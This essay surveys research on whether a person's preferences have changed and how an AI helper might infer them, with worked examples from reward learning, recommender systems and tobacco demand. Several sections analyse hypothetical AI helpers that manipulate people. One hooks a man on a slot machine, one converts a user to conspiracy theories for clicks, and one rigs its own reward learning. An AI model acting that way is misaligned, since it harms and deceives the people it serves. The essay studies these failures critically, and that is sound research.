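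Giving the helper more information over time doesn't improve this guarantee. Suppose a person reports every evening what she wanted that day, but a fair coin decides what she will want the next day. Any helper that relies on these reports averages a reward of 0 a day, while one that knew her wants in advance would get 1. The first helper's average regret over 40 days is therefore 40, so at least one reward history must give it a regret of 40 or more.

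### What a limit on drift buys

Most people's wants carry over from one day to the next. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and change by at most a fixed amount per step. They consider arbitrarily fast change both unrealistic and hard to plan for. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies their assumptions to a person's rewards, with ε as the limit per step.

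Suppose the helper knows the reward at step 0. For the next H steps it follows the policy that would be best if that reward never changed. After k steps, each reward has moved by at most εk, so the total value of any policy differs from its value under the old reward by at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2.

The helper may overrate its own policy by this amount and underrate the best policy by the same amount. Its regret is therefore at most

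εH(H + 1).

With ε = 0.01, the regret over ten steps is at most 1.1 out of a possible 20. Over 99 steps it is at most 99 out of a possible 198, which is half of the worst case. With two meals to choose from, a helper that knew nothing could guarantee the same by tossing coins. In general, the bound reaches half of the worst case after 1/ε − 1 steps.

The loss comes close to 99 only if the person was nearly indifferent at the start. Suppose salad and burgers both start at almost 0, with salad slightly ahead, and then salad loses 0.01 a day while burgers gain 0.01. Cooking salad instead of burgers loses about 0.02 on the first day, 0.04 on the second and 1.98 on the last. If salad had started at 1 and burgers at −1, the gap would have taken at least 100 days to close, and 99 days of salad would have lost nothing. If the helper asks again and learns her current reward every ten days, the most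 it can lose over the 99 days falls from 99 to 10.8.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson recommend a more cautious method than planning from the last known rewards. Their algorithm chooses the action that does best under the worst change the limit allows. This is useful when the effects of actions drift. But if only the rewards drift, all with the same limit, the worst change lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, as long as no reward reaches −1. The cautious helper then cooks the same meals as one that plans from the last known rewards.

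A bigger problem is that the limit applies to rewards, which can't be observed in behaviour. If the policy-copying reward gives ε instead of 1 to the meal she eats each day, the greedy planner still fits any record of meals, however erratic, and no reward ever changes by more than ε. Every record is therefore consistent with every limit above zero. A constant reward with a drifting planner fits even a limit of zero, and reversing the sign of every reward leaves the rate of drift unchanged. So an observer can't use her meals to estimate ε or to check the starting reward it assumed. If that reward has the wrong sign, the helper may do as badly as possible from the first day.

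### When the helper causes the change

A helper may also change the person it serves. In their appendix on manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In the paper's model, the helper acts once, before the person does. It can either leave the person alone or choose a new reward function and turn on a switch that makes the person act to maximise that reward perfectly.

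Three explanations fit the person's behaviour when the switch is on. The person may still be rational and have a new reward, may have the same reward as before and be overridden, or may be overridden and also have a new reward that happens to match the new behaviour.

The probabilities of these explanations have to come from the helper's prior. Suppose a retired man enjoys his allotment, and a helper could get him hooked on a slot-machine game instead. Leaving him alone is worth 10. The helper gives a probability of 0.1 to his really having the new reward after the override, in which case his life would be worth 100 to him, because the game is so easy to satisfy. Otherwise his old reward still counts, and by that reward a life spent on the game is worth 5. The numbers are invented, but the formula is the paper's. Overriding him has an expected value of

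0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5,

which is more than 10, so the helper overrides him. Leaving him alone is worth 10 on every explanation, because the old and new rewards agree as long as the switch is off.

Overriding has the higher expected reward at any probability above 1/19, or about 5.3%. A lower probability may not protect him, because the helper also chooses the new reward and can look for one that is easier to satisfy. At a probability of 1%, the new reward would have to be worth more than 505 for overriding to be better. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize makes up for a tiny chance of winning it. Capping rewards at 1 per step limits the prize, but the limit rises with the number of steps.

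A helper that minimises its largest possible regret also overrides him, by getting him hooked. This has a regret of 5 if his old reward is the right one, whereas leaving him at his allotment has a regret of 90 if the new reward is right. A helper that maximises the worst-case outcome would leave him alone, since that guarantees 10 and the game might give only 5.

If a person is less than fully rational, the helper can gain without inferring any new reward. It can override him so that he pursues his old reward perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if people are irrational, the machine that best serves their preferences is one that takes decisions away from them.

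Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret. Given a planner and a reward, the helper overrides the person's reward when it puts them in a situation where their own policy has high regret under that reward. Whether the allotment keeper has been overridden then depends on which explanation the observer has already accepted. Armstrong and Mindermann also admit that the definition has no natural zero point, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them too. Their formalism has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination that could separate that failure from actual interference.

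### Choosing which parent to ask

A helper that learns what someone wants while acting on it can go wrong by steering what it learns, even if it doesn't interfere with the person's choices. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as the goal. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Banking yields a reward of 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and medicine yields 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal the child ends up with.

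The child asks the mother because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking her lowers the reward under either goal, from 10 to 9 for banker and from 1 to 0 for doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward it should expect to learn. They prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards leads the agent to a guaranteed loss of this kind.

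The proposed remedy is for the agent to pursue the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, people could tell it to serve whatever they would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. In a small grid test, both parents would say "doctor" and the default was to ask the mother. The ordinary agent avoided both parents, because until it asked, it could count half of the banker's reward. It went for the money and scored −0.1 by the correct reward. The agent with the remedy went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

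Under the remedy, the helper would serve the wants the man with the allotment would have had if the helper had left him alone. That specifies which wants count, but the helper still has to work out what they are. The man's behaviour at the allotment fits the old reward and the new one equally well, because the two differ only after an override.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study the harder question of whose wants to serve when the helper knows all of them. Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has a set of states, a set of actions for the AI system, and a set of cognitive states θ that the person may be in. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. A transition rule

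T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state after each action. Any of the reward functions can evaluate any step, including a step at which the person was in a different cognitive state.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. By his natural reward, each step without them is worth 10 and each step with them is worth −100. By the conspiracy theorist's reward, a step without them is worth −100 and a step with them is worth 100. Bob starts in his natural state. The totals over three steps depend on which reward counts:

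| Reward that counts | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural reward | 30 | −300 |
| The conspiracy theorist's reward | −300 | 300 |
| The reward he has at each step | 30 | 100 |
| The reward he ends up with | 30 | 300 |

If his natural reward is the right one, always showing him conspiracy theories has a regret of 330. If the conspiracy theorist's reward is right, never showing them has a regret of 600.

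Counting the reward Bob has at each step favours converting him to a conspiracy theorist when there are three or more steps, because he loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are close to this case, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Counting only his initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have stopped being one.

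A defender of adding up each step's reward could object that −100 is too mild a penalty if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over 100 steps, converting him gives a total reward of −100 + 99 × 100 = 9,800, against 1,000 for leaving him alone. For conversion to score lower, the natural Bob would have to rate the first step below −8,900. But the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this could go on forever. Adding the rewards also only makes sense if the two Bobs' numbers are on a common scale, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

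Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence that seems wrong or is too cautious. The most cautious allows only policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every one of the person's reward functions. For Bob, that leaves only doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises this objective because doing nothing always satisfies it. This is slightly too strong, because the objective rules out doing nothing whenever another policy is better under one reward function and no worse under the rest. But such policies may be rare, and Carroll and colleagues also name this conservatism as the objective's main drawback.

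### What a cognitive state contains

A person's cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define the reward function for each state as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if applied to the person in that state. Existing methods make mistakes about how people plan, and so draw wrong conclusions about what they want. They may infer, for example, that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who has just had breakfast has stopped liking breakfast.

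The model therefore doesn't separate the reward from the planner. The café customer whose noise halved would get a new cognitive state with a stronger preference for tea. The man hooked on the slot machine would get a new state in which he loves the machine, and the model can't record that his reward stayed the same while someone overrode his choices. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count hunger or a change of belief as a change of reward, but they leave that distinction to the learning method and doubt that any method could make it fully.

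Kanwal and Tran give beliefs and preferences separate variables. Their system has to infer both from behaviour, feedback and language. Separate variables make it possible to state that someone's beliefs changed and their preferences did not, but behaviour alone still can't show whether that is true.

### The same numbers with another story

Carroll and colleagues argue that even a helper that knew every reward function and how each action would change the person might still not know what to do. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she rates each step without a nudge at 10 and each step with one at −100. When she is energised, she rates each step without a nudge at −100 and each step with one at 100, even for times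 when she would be tired.

Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the system to convert Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so if those people are right about both, every such rule gets at least one case wrong.

The argument depends on each case having a right answer. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect tired Diana's wish to be left alone can give the same answer for both cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, for example by including what makes conspiracy theories bad for Bob and exercise good for Diana. They expect that including all such information would be very hard, and that getting it from people as rewards would be even harder.

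## Checking a claim that preferences have changed

Diana's trainer might report after a month that she has come to love exercise. We can check such a report, or a study that makes a similar claim, in five steps before acting on it. This procedure is unpublished, but each step follows from the results above.

1. Write down the planner that the study or system assumes, and whether it may change.
2. Build a rival explanation that fits the behaviour equally well, by fixing the reward and letting the planner drift.
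3. List the new situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.
4. Name the assumption that excludes the rival, and ask what supports it.
5. Check whether the decision at hand depends on which explanation is right.

Suppose a streaming service reports that a viewer's taste moved from documentaries to sitcoms in March. The service treats whatever she clicks on as what she likes best, so it assumes the same greedy planner before and after March. Many reports never mention a planner, so the reader has to infer it from the method, as in this example.

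For the second step there is a general recipe. If a study uses a fixed planner p and infers the rewards R_1, …, R_T, keep R_1 throughout and define

p_t(R) = p(R + R_t − R_1).

Then p_t(R_1) = p(R_t), so the rival predicts exactly what the study's own explanation does. This assumes that rewards can take any value, as in most estimation methods. A rival with a realistic cause is more useful than one built this way, because it also has consequences elsewhere. For example, perhaps the viewer has been tired in the evenings since March and clicks on whatever is at the top of the screen, usually a sitcom.

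The service could test this by putting a documentary at the top for a week. If her taste has changed, she will scroll past it, and if she just takes the top title, she will watch it. But if she scrolls past it, someone defending the top-title explanation can say that she takes the first title under half an hour long. If she watches it, someone defending the changed-taste explanation can say that her taste moved back that week. Without restrictions, either explanation can always be adjusted afterwards to fit the result, so the test is informative only if both sides commit to their predictions beforehand.

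We can exclude the rival explanation if we assume that she picks titles in the same way as before. Evidence that she had started typing the names of sitcoms into the search box would support this assumption. That evidence relies on the further assumption that people search for what they want to watch, which few would dispute.

Both explanations give the same forecast of her clicks on the usual screen, so a service that only wants that forecast doesn't need to choose between them. A service that wants to recommend what she would enjoy has to weigh two errors: recommending sitcoms if her taste hasn't changed, and recommending documentaries if it has. Suppose the second error is four times as bad for her as the first. Sitcoms are then the better choice whenever the probability of a change is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If that probability is between 40% and 90% under every reasonable prior, the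 service can recommend sitcoms without settling whether her taste has changed.

### Looking inside the agent

When two explanations fit an agent's behaviour equally well, its inner workings may still distinguish them. In Appendix C of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann write out two algorithms for Alice's hand of poker. The cards on the table are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, giving her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of 990 possible hands, but he has been playing very confidently.

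The first algorithm estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. The first seems to belong to someone who wants money and the second to someone who wants to lose to Bob. Both call in this hand, but in other hands they can differ:

| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Algorithm for money | Algorithm for love |
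|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | Call | Call |
| Strong | Hesitant | Call | Fold |
| Weak | Confident | Fold | Call |
| Weak | Hesitant | Fold | Fold |

An observer could therefore tell these two algorithms apart by watching more hands. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but they note that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people.

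Observing more hands would not separate every pair of explanations. If we rename the first algorithm's variable from "chance of winning" to "chance of losing", the algorithm seems to describe an Alice who wants to lose and wrongly thinks that strong cards lose. Its steps are unchanged, so her policy is the same in every hand. *Poker example*, a post about the same situation, concludes that Alice's behaviour constrains only the combination of her beliefs and preferences, not either one alone. Reading her code doesn't help unless we know what its variables mean. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of symbol grounding, which is harder for a brain because nobody has labelled its variables.

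The same difficulty arises when the agent changes. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* has a version of the algorithm that mixes the two estimates:

P = a × (estimate from cards) + (1 − a) × (estimate from Bob's behaviour),

and calls if P is above one half. Suppose the estimate from the cards is 0.999 and the estimate from Bob's behaviour is 0.1. With a = 0.9, P is about 0.91 and Alice calls. If a falls to 0.3, P is about 0.37 and she folds. She would also fold if a stayed at 0.9 and someone changed "above one half" to "below one half". An inspector with both versions of the code could see which line had changed, which no one could learn from the two actions. It would be natural to call the first a change in how she judges her chances and the second a change in what she wants. But a programmer could produce the second change by replacing P with 1 − P and leaving the final comparison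 alone, and then it would look like a change in her beliefs.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could partly close this gap in humans, by showing how the brain handles particular concepts. Research on artificial neural networks shows how much such readings depend on assumptions. To test whether a network implements some algorithm, researchers look for a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. They then transplant part of that activity from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak conditions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. In one experiment, the maps passed the test 100% of the time on language models with random weights,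 which had learned nothing. The task involved working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

An unrestricted map, like an unrestricted planner, can fit anything. With a flexible enough map, an analyst could presumably find either a changed reward or a changed planner in the same network. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise if the map has to be linear, but that restriction assumes networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so. Inspection still has some value. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to pass the test perfectly, which suggests that a map's simplicity carries some information about what the network has learned.

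People who study minds also disagree about which part of a mind to read values from. In the discussion under *What is the alignment problem*, one participant places the value function in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and describes it as whatever drives decisions. Another had thought that people's estimates of their own values drive decisions, but gave this up because people sometimes do things that are obviously against their values even at the time. If a scan showed a change in the striatum, the first participant could therefore conclude that the person's values had changed, while the second might conclude only that what drives their behaviour had changed.

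### Learning the planner from known rewards

If we knew what someone wanted in some tasks, we could learn how they plan from those tasks and then infer what they want in others. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, discounted the future hyperbolically, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version.

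The researchers trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning in 7,000 tasks with known rewards. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks. They scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal plan for it and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward that plan collected. They compared this method with networks trained to imitate a perfect or noisily rational planner, and with networks that learned the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards.

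| Method | Average share of the possible reward | Moves predicted correctly for the perfect planner when the walls changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Learn both together, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

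The last row shows the no-free-lunch theorem in practice. With nothing to keep the learned planner close to rational, the method recovered almost nothing of what the agents wanted, yet it predicted the perfect planner's moves better than any other method. Its score was 2.6% for every type of agent, which suggests that the learned planner explained the behaviour by itself and the inferred rewards hardly mattered. So if someone supports a claim that preferences have changed by showing that a model predicts well in new situations, this alone doesn't show that the model has the right reward.

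Learning a planner also introduces error, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the agent planned perfectly, Shah and colleagues recovered 98.1% of the possible reward with an exact planning algorithm and 86.9% with the learned planner. But the exact algorithm recovered only 8.7% for a noisy version of the same agent, because it was the wrong algorithm for that agent. If a person's bias is known, it can even make their rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one and so reveals which it is.

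All of this requires the agent to plan in the same way in the tasks with known rewards and in the others. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. A claim that preferences changed between January and June also requires the planner learned in January to still apply in June. Otherwise, a change in noise will again look like a change in preference.

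An observer could avoid this by repeating the known tasks at both dates. Suppose the café customer, whose choice of tea rose from 73% to 88%, also plays a simple game for small sums of money. If she picks the better-paid option 73% of the time in the first period and 88% in the second, her noise has probably halved and her preference for tea may not have changed. If she picks it 73% of the time in both periods, her preference for tea has probably doubled. Her planner can change between dates, but it has to be the same in the café as in the game. The observer also has to assume that another preference, her preference for money, has stayed the same. If she has come to care twice as much about money, she will pick the better-paid option more often even though her noise is unchanged.

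### Asking people whether they have changed

The theorem also applies if we ask the café customer whether she likes tea more than she used to, because her answer is another action. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that one of the simplest explanations of people's behaviour is still that they are always rational and that everything they say is a "speech act", like a dishonest politician's speech, which we wouldn't take literally.

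To use her answer as evidence, we need to know how often people report a change when there was one and when there wasn't. If 80% of people whose tastes have changed say so, and 20% of people whose tastes haven't changed also report a change, her report multiplies the odds of a change by four. If both figures are 60%, her report leaves the odds the same. Estimating these figures requires cases where we already know whether someone's tastes changed.

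Reports of change also depend on memory. *It is not that human values are particularly stable* argues that people partly rationalise, so it is never fully clear what their true values were in the past. Asking at both dates and comparing the answers avoids relying on memory, though the customer may not mean the same thing by "seven out of ten" each time. The answers may also depend on whether the question is about desires or values. One participant in the discussion under *What is the alignment problem* expects someone who stays in bed past the alarm, and will probably miss the train, to deny that this accords with their values. The person clearly has some desire to stay in bed, so surveys of desires and of values could reach different conclusions about the same behaviour.

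Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for interpreting what people say. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", are enough for an algorithm to learn what a preference is. It can then learn people's preferences from psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about what they want. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The moral preference for purity, for instance, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The algorithm would treat the same psychology papers only as text that people had written, not as evidence of their preferences.

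In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a gap between the two may be due to bias. The comparison could help check whether preferences have changed. If a man stops going to the gym but still approves of going, his planning has probably changed. If he also stops approving of it, his preferences may have changed. Martin acknowledges that the comparison works only if switching from action to approval affects biases more than it affects preferences. It would also miss a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

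### Changed values or changed beliefs about them

A person who sincerely reports a change may have been wrong about what they wanted before. One participant in the discussion under *What is the alignment problem* thinks that people estimate their own values and revise those estimates much as they revise other beliefs. On this view, "I thought I valued X but realized I didn't really" is the typical case, and "I used to value X but now I don't" is unusual. Others in the discussion hold that a person has definite values at any given time and that learning from rewards changes the values themselves. One of them imagines freezing a brain so that it can no longer learn. Its values would then be whatever its behaviour tends to bring about, and they would change when learning resumed.

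In the theorem's terms, on the first view the reward is fixed and the planner changes over time. If a person believes at step t that her reward is R̂_t, her planner ignores her true reward and returns p(R̂_t). If R̂_t equals the reward that she has at that step on the second view, the two views predict the same behaviour.

A change in preferences and a mistake about them have different implications for a helper. Suppose a lawyer gives up her career at forty to become a gardener. If she was wrong about what she wanted, a helper who had understood her better would have steered her away from law school. If her values changed, law was right for her at twenty, and the same advice would have been bad.

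The first view becomes testable if we assume that people revise beliefs about their values sensibly. Such a person can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction, because she would already have moved it. So if a student expects to care more about gardens at fifty than she does now, and turns out to be right, this looks more like a real change of values. The view also has trouble explaining changes in a well-tested preference. Someone who stops liking olives after eating them weekly for forty years had plenty of time to find out whether she liked them. But a defender can reply that people are bad at estimating their own values, which makes the view much harder to test. The participant who proposed the view concedes that it is hard to check, since most people don't keep track of whether their values changed or only their beliefs about them, and asking them probably wouldn't measure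 this.

### The five steps applied to tobacco

Adams and colleagues concluded that British smokers' tastes must have changed. Their model uses a fixed planner that always chooses the best affordable bundle, and it doesn't represent beliefs separately from tastes. Anything people learned about smoking therefore appears as a change in taste.

The obvious rival is that smokers always wanted to avoid heart disease and came to believe that smoking causes it. Let v(q) be the value of a bundle q apart from any harm to health, x the amount of tobacco in it, c the cost of heart disease to the smoker, and b_t the risk per unit of tobacco that the smoker believes in at time t. The smoker then maximises

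v(q) − c b_t x,

where v and c never change. This is the same as the model of Adams and colleagues, with a base utility of v(q) − c b_1 x and a taste change of α_t = −c(b_t − b_1). If c is large enough, believed risks between 0 and 1 can reproduce any series of taste changes they infer. The rival therefore fits every purchase as well as their explanation does.

Independent evidence supports the claim. Adams and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of people who believed smoking causes heart disease rose from 25.8% in 1984 to 80.6% in 1996. It rose from 39.8% to 72.4% among less educated people and from 45.2% to 83.3% among the more educated. The size of the rise is uncertain because the 1984 figures are inconsistent, with an overall share lower than the share in either group. The gap between the groups widened from 5.4 to 10.9 points, which agrees with the finding that willingness to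 pay fell further among the more educated. Adams and colleagues consider this suggestive and leave a formal test to later work.

One test is to offer people a cigarette they believe is harmless. If only beliefs have changed, people would be as willing to pay for it as they would have been in 1980 had they thought smoking harmless then. If they have lost their taste for tobacco, they would pay less. Another test is to look at doctors who already knew the risks in 1980, whose willingness to pay should have changed little if beliefs were the cause. Neither test would be decisive against the belief explanation if its assumptions were unrestricted. If people refused the harmless cigarette, a defender of that explanation could say that they didn't trust the claim that it was harmless. Heavy smokers may also have been slower to believe the warnings, which could explain the finding that education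 made no significant difference among them. Adams and colleagues instead point to evidence that nicotine addiction is partly genetic.

We could rule out the rival explanation only by assuming that beliefs about the risks did not change, and the surveys contradict that assumption. Adams and colleagues don't assume it, since they expected tastes to change partly *because* people had learned about the risks. They also describe information campaigns as a kind of tax on taste, so their word "taste" covers beliefs as well as wants. Their result supports the claim that willingness to pay for tobacco changed, but not the stronger claim that people came to want different things. The surveys don't prove the rival explanation either, because people who had given up smoking for other reasons may have become more willing to say that it is harmful.

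Whether this matters depends on the policy. A finance ministry estimating how a higher tax would affect sales can use either explanation, because both predict the same purchases at every price as long as tastes and beliefs stay the same. A health ministry planning another campaign about heart disease needs to know which explanation is right. If beliefs drove the decline, the campaign could still persuade people who did not accept the link in 1996, who made up 27.6% of the less educated and 16.7% of the more educated. If tastes changed for some other reason, persuading them might make little difference. The explanation also affects how we judge what smokers bought in 1980. If they didn't know the risks, many of them bought more tobacco than they would have wanted if they had known, and earlier warnings would have served them better. If their tastes changed later, their purchases in 1980 may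 have been what they wanted.
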